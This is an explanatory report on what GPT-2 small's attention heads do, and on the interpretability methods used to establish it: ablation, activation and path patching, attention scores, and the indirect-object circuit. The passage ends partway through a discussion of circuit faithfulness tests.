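# What GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads do: the evidence and the count

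## The model, its attention heads, and what counts as knowing a head's function

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. It has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and anyone can download it and run it on a laptop. Largely for that reason, it has become a standard model to study in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers examine a trained network's internal parts to work out what it computes. Much of this work concerns the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from one word to another. The heads' weights come from training, and no one designed their functions, so researchers have to infer what each one does.

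Text enters the model as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position, and passes these vectors through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Each head and MLP reads from the vector at a position and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and any later part can read what earlier parts have added. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit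 means a higher probability. Layers and heads both count from 0, so "head 9.9", or L9H9, is head 9 of layer 9.

### One head, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which one person gives something to another. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma. We will look at what head 9.9 does at the last token, "to".

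The head multiplies the residual-stream vector at "to" by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query of 64 numbers. It multiplies the vector at each of the 14 tokens, including "to", by a second matrix, $W_K$, to get a key of 64 numbers for each token. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), gives 14 raw scores, which the softmax function converts into 14 positive weights that sum to one. These weights form one row of the head's attention pattern. Each row covers only the current token and those before it, so the row for "Mary", the second token, has two entries. Wang and colleagues report that head 9.9 and two similar heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name at "to".

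A third matrix, $W_V$, then makes a value of 64 numbers from each token's vector. The head adds up these values in proportion to the weights, so that the mixture consists largely of whatever came from the position of "Mary". Finally $W_O$ expands the mixture to 768 numbers, and the head adds them to the residual stream at "to". With $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, the whole operation is:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

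(The formulas omit some learned constants, and also layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before each read.)

The four matrices act only in pairs. The attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, and the output depends on the other two through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call the corresponding computations the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the head's query, key and value vectors have only 64 entries each. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes the QK matrix as capturing where information comes from and the OV matrix as capturing what information moves.

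The two circuits are strictly separable. If the attention pattern is frozen, a head's output is a linear function of its input, and a source token has the same effect at every position that attends to it equally. Elhage and colleagues show that this separation limits what a head can do. In a one-layer model, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because it cannot match the word it promotes to the word it attends from. Their exact results hold for toy models with no more than two layers and no MLPs. GPT-2 small has an MLP after every set of heads, so multiplying matrices from input token to output logit gives at best an approximation.

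### How a later head uses an earlier one

A head in layer 9 reads a residual stream that contains the output of every head in layers 0 to 8. It reads that stream through three matrices, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition.

All three kinds of composition occur in the sentence about Mary and John. Head 8.10 adds a signal at "to" that enters the query of head 9.9 and turns its attention away from "John"; this is Q-composition. Head 8.10 gets its information by V-composition. It attends to the second "John", which earlier heads have marked as a repeat, and its values carry that mark forward. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on K-composition. An earlier head stores information at each token about the token before it, and the induction head's keys include it. Q- and K-composition change where the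 later head attends, while V-composition chains two movements of information, so that the pair of heads behaves like one "virtual" head.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Most of these pairs need not interact, because each head writes into only 64 of the 768 dimensions and two heads can easily use directions that do not overlap.

### Where it looks, what it writes, and whether it matters

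An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, and it is the easiest thing to plot. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that undermined the practice, common for some years, of reading such plots as explanations of what a model was doing. In some experiments, very different attention patterns produced the same predictions, and in others, removing the most heavily attended tokens often made little difference. GPT-2 small's heads also often put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the average weight on that token is 0.563 across layers 4 to 11.

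Even an accurate description of a head's attention pattern shows only which positions the head attends to. By the middle layers, the vector at a full stop may hold a summary of the preceding sentence, so a head that attends there may be collecting that summary rather than responding to punctuation. To learn what a head writes, one has to examine its OV circuit or its output. Only an intervention can show whether the model's prediction depends on that output.

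### Direct logit attribution

The simplest measure of what a head writes is its contribution to the logits. The final residual stream vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum of contributions from these parts. (Layer normalisation is not quite linear, so researchers usually hold its scaling factor fixed.) Researchers generally measure the contribution to a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. For a head with output $h$ at the final position, this contribution is the dot product of the scaled $h$ with the difference between two unembedding vectors, the one for "Mary" minus the one for "John".

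*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the TransformerLens software library, calculates this on eight prompts. The average logit difference is 3.55, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. Head 9.9 alone contributes 2.99 of that, and several other heads also make large contributions, some of them negative. However, direct logit attribution doesn't measure the effect a head has through other heads. Head 8.10 helps produce the answer by redirecting head 9.9's attention, and almost none of that help appears in its own direct contribution.

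### Ablation

To ablate a head is to replace its output with something else and see what changes. The choice of replacement matters a good deal.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and removing it does damage unrelated to the head's function. They found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. Their reference set kept the grammar of the original sentences but used three unrelated names, so the average preserves what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is. Resample ablation uses the head's output from another text, picked at random. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025)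 adopts it as the most realistic of the three, on the grounds that zeros and averages can both take the model too far from activations it could actually produce.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation both delete the information that varies across the reference texts and keep whatever is constant. A head that does the same thing on every text in the set will therefore appear to do nothing. Mean ablation runs the model with one averaged output, whereas resample ablation, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, averages the effects of many different outputs. The two methods can give different answers because the model is not linear. A figure for a head's "importance" therefore means little without the type of ablation and the reference texts used.

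Ablation and direct logit attribution can also disagree sharply. By direct logit attribution, head 9.9 contributes 2.99 to the logit difference, so removing the head should leave about 0.57. When TransformerLens zero-ablates the head at the last token, the logit difference falls only to 2.92, because later heads compensate for most of the reduction, an effect called self-repair.

### Activation patching and path patching

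Activation patching replaces activations more selectively. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on both, and copies a chosen activation from one run into the other. TransformerLens pairs each "clean" prompt with a "corrupted" one in which the other person does the giving. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. A patch scores 0 if it recovers nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result.

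Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary to maintain it. If two heads do the same job, restoring one brings the behaviour back but corrupting one has no effect, so a researcher who ran only the second experiment would dismiss both. If a behaviour needs both heads at once, corrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a similar split in an idealised model, where the quantity that governs success under patching does not in general bound the quantity that governs damage under ablation.

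Patching can also test a head's attention pattern and its values separately, by copying across only one of them. On the name prompts, TransformerLens finds that heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 matter through their patterns, as do late heads such as 9.9. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 matter through their values. They attend to the same place in both prompts, but the values there differ.

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the effect to a chosen route from a sending head to a receiving part, such as another head's queries or the final logits. They first run the model on the original sentence and on one with different names, saving all activations. They then run the original again, with the sender's output taken from the altered sentence and every other head frozen at its original output, and record the receiver's new input.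 In a last run on the original, they replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that patching a component is the same as patching every connection that leads out of it.

All of these results hold for the prompts used. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts of the model that deal with the person. It misses the parts that establish that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

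### Four standards of proof

A label such as "induction head" or "name-mover head" can rest on a quick look at a plot or on months of experiments. This report uses four standards of evidence, ordered from weakest to strongest, to distinguish such claims.

A head's role is *described* when someone has named it after looking at the head's attention patterns or at texts on which the head is active. For example, TransformerLens plots head 3.0 on a single sentence, where it attends from the second "John" to the first. Calling it a "duplicate-token head" from that plot alone would be a description. The name may well be right, but one sentence cannot rule out many other explanations for why the head attends to the first "John".

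A role is *scored* when the same test is applied to every head and yields a number. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defining induction heads by their measured behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where neither grammar nor meaning can account for the result. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on random tokens and found that heads 4.11 and 2.2 have the highest average attention to the preceding token. A separate TransformerLens run gives head 2.2 a score of 0.482. Scores form a continuum, so someone must choose a cut-off. A score based only on attention also doesn't measure what the head writes. According to TransformerLens, its induction score picks up heads that suppress the repeated token as well as heads that promote it.

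A head's role is *tested on a task* when, on a defined set of prompts, intervening on the head changes the model's output as the role predicts. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 meet this standard as name movers. Path patching from them to the logits causes a large drop in the logit difference, and their OV circuits copy names in general, more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

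Researchers disagree about how much such tests show. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that information can be present in a component, attributed to it, or open to disturbance there without the model causally using it, and that researchers routinely conflate these findings. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, reports an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. On questions that add or subtract clock times, ablating a small set of heads did selective damage, and restoring the leading head's activity over the prompt repaired 82% of it. The head was necessary, but it carried broad context rather than the choice of operation. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while a control that did not change the operation raised it by 1.338.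 The result may not hold for GPT-2 small, but it is a good reason to read "tested on a task" as a claim only about that task.

A role is *explained on ordinary text* when an account of the head predicts its behaviour across text that nobody selected to suit the account, and someone has measured how much of the head's effect the account covers. This standard is much stricter than the previous one, because a head may have several unrelated roles and a single task will exercise only some of them. On the name task, for example, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name, which looks counterproductive. On ordinary text, it generally lowers the prediction of a token that already has a high probability and that appeared earlier in the passage. This role is known as copy suppression, and the head's behaviour on the name task is one instance of it.

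## Heads identified by where they look: previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads

The simplest way to find heads with a particular role is to choose a text on which such heads should show a specific attention pattern, then measure how closely each head matches it. For the three roles in this section, the text is a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens are random, a head that consistently attends to one place must be responding to position or repetition.

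Yamagiwa and colleagues ran this test on all 144 heads. They drew 100 tokens at random from roughly the first 20,000 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary, because later entries tend to be rare, and repeated them to make a sequence of 200. They then averaged each head's attention over 128 such sequences.

### The three scores

Take a block of $T$ tokens and its copy. At position $i$ in the copy, a previous-token head should attend to position $i-1$. A duplicate-token head should attend to position $i-T$, where the same token appeared in the first block. An induction head should attend to position $i-T+1$, which holds the token that followed that earlier appearance. Each score is the head's average attention at the predicted place, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight from position $i$ to position $j$:

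$$s_{\text{prev}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i>1} A_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad s_{\text{dup}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i>T} A_{i,\,i-T}, \qquad s_{\text{ind}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i>T} A_{i,\,i-T+1}$$

Suppose the block is "fox lamp seven green" and its copy occupies positions 5 to 8. At the second "lamp", position 6, a previous-token head should attend to "fox" at position 5, a duplicate-token head to the first "lamp" at position 2, and an induction head to "seven" at position 3. If a head puts weights of 0.80, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.94 on its induction targets at positions 5 to 8, its induction score is their average, 0.90. That leaves an average of only 0.10 for everything else, so the head cannot also score highly as a duplicate-token head.

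In the 200-token test, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.02 as a previous-token head and about 0.007 as a duplicate-token or induction head. Head 4.11 has the highest previous-token score, 0.988, and head 3.7 is next at 0.533. Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10 and 7.2 have the highest induction scores, from 0.936 down to 0.849, and head 10.1 is next at 0.474. Only two heads have high duplicate-token scores, head 0.5 at 0.703 and head 3.0 at 0.660. Head 0.1 is next at 0.133, and no other head reaches 0.05.

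### Induction takes two heads

An induction head depends on an earlier head through K-composition. In the sequence "fox lamp ... fox", it has to attend from the second "fox" to "lamp", but the embedding of "lamp" doesn't record that it came after "fox".

At the first "lamp", a previous-token head attends one place back to "fox" and adds information about "fox" to the residual stream there. At the second "fox", the induction head forms its query from the current token. Its key at "lamp" includes the information about "fox", so the query and key match and the head attends to "lamp". Its OV circuit then copies "lamp" to the current position, which raises the logit for "lamp".

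The previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head it supplies. Head 4.11 meets this requirement, since it is in layer 4 and the five strongest induction heads are in layers 5 to 7. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated from the weights, for every pair of heads, how strongly the directions the earlier head writes to line up with those the later head reads from. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the study of name completion.) For each of the five induction heads, head 4.11 ranks first among the heads that could supply the keys. The calculation uses no text, so it supports the two-step account independently of the attention patterns, though it shows only that the heads are well placed to communicate.

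### How a head finds the previous token

GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, which it adds to the embedding of the token at that position before the first layer. A head could use these position embeddings to find the previous token. Head 4.11 does not seem to depend on them in this way. Its attention pattern hardly changes when the position embeddings are averaged in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share the same one.

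The more precise information seems to come from the fact that heads can attend only backwards. Early previous-token heads such as 2.2 give higher raw scores to later positions near the current token. This alone would give the highest score to the current token, the latest position they can attend to. But these heads also give a low score to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token ends up with the highest score.

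Suppose the raw scores at the last four positions would be 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, but the current token's match with itself lowers the last score to 0.5. After the softmax, the previous token gets about 46% of the attention and the token before it gets 28%. This method favours the previous token but doesn't isolate it, which fits the middling scores of the early heads, such as head 2.2's score of 0.485 in the test by Yamagiwa and colleagues.

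Head 4.11's raw scores peak at the previous token, whereas those of the earlier heads dip at the current one. It probably combines the outputs of several less precise heads in layers 1 to 3. That would also explain why it has difficulty when the same token occurs twice in a row, since those heads avoid tokens that match the current one. Wang found that the heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position embeddings more strongly than expected by chance, while almost all other heads read them less strongly. This fits the explanation, but much of the other evidence is plots of a few heads, and the mechanism is less certain than the attention patterns.

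Whatever the exact mechanism, induction depends heavily on information about position. Wang measured the model's copying ability as the "induction gain", the prediction loss on a block of random tokens minus the loss on its copy. Wang then deleted two of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, chosen because they carry a lot of information about position and little about tokens. This removed 92.3% of the gain, while deleting two random dimensions removed 0.2%. It also raised the loss on ordinary text substantially, by 1.6 nats, so the model uses these dimensions for much more than induction.

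### Why the published lists differ

Four studies have published lists or counts of these heads, and the totals vary widely. Wang and colleagues name three previous-token heads, Yamagiwa and colleagues name ten, and Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, counts 11. The totals for induction heads range from four to 16. Balogh gives layer ranges for the previous-token and induction heads, but doesn't give the individual head numbers or the cut-off.

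| Role | Wang and colleagues | Yamagiwa and colleagues | Wang | Balogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 2.9, 4.11 | 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.2, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 4.11, 5.6, 6.8 | no list | 11 heads in layers 2–6 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.1, 0.5, 3.0 | no list | 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 (as "membership testers") |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.0, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 | 16 heads in layers 5–11 |

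Most of the spread comes from the rules for inclusion. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that help complete a sentence with the right name, a task in which induction heads help signal that a name is repeated. Their list leaves out strong induction heads that they did not find important for that task, and includes some with modest scores, such as 5.8 and 5.9, which are not among the ten highest induction scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues report. Their list also includes head 0.10, which is not among the ten highest duplicate-token scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced it with head 0.5, which has the highest duplicate-token score.

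For each of the other two roles, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads and labelled those that had no label already. All ten previous-token candidates received the label, but only six of the ten induction candidates did, because the study of name completion had already classed heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.7 as various kinds of name-mover head. Head 5.0 is therefore on the induction list with a score of 0.425, while head 10.1 is not, despite its higher score of 0.474.

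Wang took the five heads with the highest induction scores on blocks of 128 tokens. The same five score highest in the test by Yamagiwa and colleagues, and the wide gap below them makes five a reasonable cutoff. The tenth-highest induction score in that test is 0.367, so a list of 16 heads based on its scores, as long as Balogh's, would include heads that give their induction targets little more than a third of their attention.

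Below the top head, 4.11, the previous-token scores have no comparable gap. They decline gradually from 0.533 in second place to 0.330 in tenth. A cut-off of 0.8 would give one previous-token head and five induction heads, while a cut-off of 0.4 would give six previous-token heads and nine induction heads. The number of previous-token heads in GPT-2 small is therefore largely a matter of convention.

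Every list that gives head numbers includes 2.2, 2.9 and 4.11 as previous-token heads, and 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads. Heads 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10 are equally well supported as induction heads, since only the list drawn from the name task omits them. Head 0.1 is the only head on all three duplicate-token lists, if Balogh's membership testers count as duplicate-token heads.

### Balogh's study of repeated tokens

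Balogh asked whether some heads test for membership, meaning that they detect whether the current token has already appeared anywhere in the context. Balogh compared such heads to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set of items in a fixed number of bits. A Bloom filter never misses an item it has stored, but it gives more false alarms as it fills up.

The first experiment used 100 sets of three sentences. In each set, one sentence repeated a word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Another had no repeated content word, and the third replaced the repeat with a synonym such as "physician". For each head, Balogh divided the average attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence by the average attention from a unique word to a random earlier position. Four heads had ratios, or "selectivities", of 51 or more, and the next highest was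 2.7. The four were also more selective than layer-matched comparison heads on 761 passages of Wikipedia text, where the comparison heads averaged 0.6.

The false-alarm experiment put between 5 and 180 different tokens into the context, followed by tokens that had not appeared before. Balogh counted a false alarm whenever a new token gave the earlier text more than 0.1 of its attention. In an earlier version, sequences grew longer as the number of different tokens increased, so either the length or the number of different tokens could have caused a change. The controlled version padded every sequence to 200 tokens.

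| Head | Selectivity, test sentences | Selectivity, Wikipedia | False alarms, 5 tokens | False alarms, 20 tokens | False alarms, 180 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 146 | 49.3 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 74 | 53.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 1.11 | 53 | 22.6 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 51 | 15.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Heads 0.1 and 0.5 are clearly good at distinguishing repeats from new tokens. They are too good to be ordinary Bloom filters, since a 64-bit filter holding 180 items would give false alarms more than 94% of the time. Their errors depend on how similar a new token is to an earlier one. When Balogh replaced the repeated word with words that had increasingly different embeddings, false alarms fell steadily, and head 0.5 stopped responding sooner than head 1.11. Head 1.11 responded to synonyms 15% of the time, and head 0.5 never did.

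Balogh argues that head 1.11 does follow the Bloom filter formula, in which the false-alarm rate for $n$ stored items is

$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

with $m$ the number of bits and $k$ the number of hash functions, the rules that assign items to bits. With $m = 5$ and $k = 0.86$, the formula gives about 62% for 5 tokens and 97% for 20, very close to the measured rates. But the fit is weak evidence. It uses five measurements, three of which are already at 100%, so in effect two adjustable numbers are fitted to two points. A real filter also can't have 0.86 of a hash function. The safer conclusion is that head 1.11 responds to repeats but soon becomes unreliable as the context fills with different tokens.

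### The case of head 3.0

Head 3.0 had originally looked like the best Bloom filter of the four. But when Balogh fixed the sequence length, its false-alarm rate was 100% even with only five different tokens in the context. The rate stayed at 100% when Balogh varied the length and kept the number of different tokens at 50. The original curve had come from the changing length, so Balogh reclassified 3.0 as a "prefix-attention head", which attends to all the earlier text whether or not the current token has appeared in it.

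The control rules out the Bloom filter account of head 3.0, but it is much weaker evidence that the head doesn't detect repeats. When there is no earlier copy of a token, a head's attention still has to go somewhere. On the random tokens of Yamagiwa and colleagues, heads 0.1 and 1.11 put 0.918 and 0.900 of their attention on the current token. Head 0.5 averages only 0.639 because much of its attention moves to the earlier copy once the block repeats. In the first block, its attention to the current token must average at least 0.98. A head that falls back on the current token gives little attention to earlier text, so it avoids false alarms.

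Head 3.0 puts only 0.163 of its attention on the current token. If it usually attends by default to a fixed earlier position, such as the first token, it will fail the control every time, however well it detects repeats. The comparison heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10, three of the model's most precise induction heads, also had false-alarm rates of 100%.

Attending equally to all the earlier text would not produce a selectivity of 51 either, because it would raise attention to random positions as much as to repeats. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured a duplicate-token score of 0.660 for head 3.0, nearly a hundred times what evenly spread attention would give. Balogh ranks the head only 50th of 144 on a duplicate-token measure, but does not describe the measure in enough detail to explain the conflict. On balance, "duplicate-token head" remains the better label for 3.0.

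### Limits of attention tests

These scores alone support a role only to the standard of "scored", because heads known for other roles can also score high. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has the tenth-highest induction score, and the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 also score above 0.4.

A head's score also depends on the text used. Head 1.11 gives an earlier copy of the current token 0.478 of its attention in Balogh's short sentences but only 0.030 in the 200-token random sequences, where it would hardly qualify as a duplicate-token head. Repeated random blocks also can't be used to measure how much context an induction head needs. By the middle of the second block, dozens of preceding tokens match the first, so a head that needs one matching token and a head that needs several will behave alike. Head 5.1 seems to need several, as its learned features, discussed later, suggest.

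Measuring how much these heads matter requires ablation. Balogh mean-ablated heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 together and measured perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. Perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. If the heads only detected repeats, ablating them should have raised perplexity more on sentences with a repeat, so at least one of the four, most likely 0.1, must also do something else.

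Wang used the same kind of ablation on repeated random blocks. Ablating the five strongest induction heads together removed 60.8% of the induction gain, compared with a median of 0.5% for matched random sets of heads. The five therefore also meet the standard of "tested on a task" as a group. Ablating head 4.11, which has the highest previous-token score in the model and the best-placed connection to all five, removed only 1.9% of the gain.

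## Heads identified on one task: completing a sentence with the right name

Most of researchers' names for GPT-2 small's heads come from a single study. Wang and colleagues picked one thing the model does well and traced that behavior back from the output, head by head, as far as layer 0, rather than testing every head for a pattern chosen in advance. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

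The task is indirect object identification. For example, a sentence that begins "After John and Mary went to the store," and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Run in TransformerLens, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 70.07% and "John" 4.54%. Their logits are 18.09 and 15.35, a logit difference of 2.74. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates filled with common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

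One way to solve the task is to note every name in the sentence, cross out any name that occurs twice, and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the 26 heads do roughly this.

### The route through the sentence

In the first step, previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend from "and" to the token before it, the first "John", and add information about "John" to the residual stream at "and".

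At the second "John", two groups of heads detect the repeat. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "and", using the information that the previous-token heads left there. An induction head would normally then raise the logit of "and", which doesn't help with this task, but the output of both groups also depends on where the first "John" was. It can therefore indicate that position as well as the fact that the name has occurred before. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode this. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have similar but more diffuse attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call these "fuzzy" duplicate-token and induction heads.

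The remaining steps take place at the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. From there, S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and copy the signal that the name is repeated. This signal changes the queries of the name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, so that they attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", whose logit they raise.

Negative name-mover heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this is a form of hedging that protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. Later work explains head 10.7's behaviour as copy suppression. The last class, the backup name movers, contributes little until researchers remove the regular name movers.

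| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
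| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

These are 18% of the model's heads, but the account covers each of them at only one position. The example has 16 tokens, so there are 2,304 combinations of head and position, and the circuit uses about 1.1% of them.

### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues located the heads in four rounds of path patching, using altered sentences with three unrelated names. If patching a route lowered the logit difference, that route carried information needed for the task.

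The first round tested the direct route from every head to the logits. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise. Two further measurements support the label "name mover". First, across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Second, Wang and colleagues computed a copying score for each head. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The score is how often the name was among the top five logits, and it was above 95% for all three name movers. For the negative heads they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, and the score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

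The next step was to find why the name movers attend to "Mary". Heads attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so the name movers' keys at "Mary" can't reflect the later repetition of "John". The second round of tests, on routes into the name movers' queries at "to", identified the four S-inhibition heads, which give the second "John" an average of 0.51 of their attention. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

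To find out what the S-inhibition heads send, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with the same heads' output on altered sentences. The table shows four of the six alterations, applied to the example.

| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | Repeated name | Position of its first occurrence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After John and Mary ..., John gave ... | same | same | 3.55 |
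| After Tom and Anna ..., Tom gave ... | unrelated | same | 2.45 |
| After Mary and John ..., John gave ... | same | swapped | −0.99 |
| After John and Mary ..., Mary gave ... | swapped | swapped | −3.16 |

The heads therefore send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Changing the position alone makes the model prefer the wrong name. The sum $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$ fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the same, an unrelated or the swapped name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, but the study did not determine exactly what the position signal encodes.

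The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. In the third round, Wang and colleagues tested routes into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John" and found heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9. When they replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. These earlier heads therefore supply the position signal but hardly any of the name signal. The S-inhibition heads presumably read the name from the second "John", which they already attend to.

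A separate test of the S-inhibition heads' keys identified the three fuzzy heads. The evidence for them is weaker. Head 5.8, for example, gives "and" less than 0.1 of its attention, and it is a hypothesis that the three amplify the position signal. In the last round, which tested the induction heads' keys at "and", heads 2.2 and 4.11 contributed most.

Path patching would miss a head that has no effect until another head stops working. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only after ablating all three name movers, which reduced the logit difference by just 5%. They counted as backups the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had a direct effect above 2%, and they call the 2% cut-off arbitrary. The eight heads behave differently. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers even before the ablation, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names, and 11.2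 prefers the first "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", but they describe it as copying that name in the main text and as writing against it in an appendix.

### Three tests of the whole circuit

Finding 26 heads that matter doesn't show that they are the right 26. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every other head, and also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where the account gives them no role. They then set three criteria:

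- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, so that removing the same heads has the same effect on the circuit and the model.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so that each head makes a difference in at least one setting.

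In the faithfulness test, the gap between the circuit's score and the model's was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. (In one run in the paper's minimality results, the intact circuit scored only 2.62, or 74%, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.) But faithfulness is a weak test of whether a head belongs in the circuit, because a simpler circuit with half the heads had a gap of only 0.1. It kept 13 heads and left out the negative, backup and fuzzy ones.

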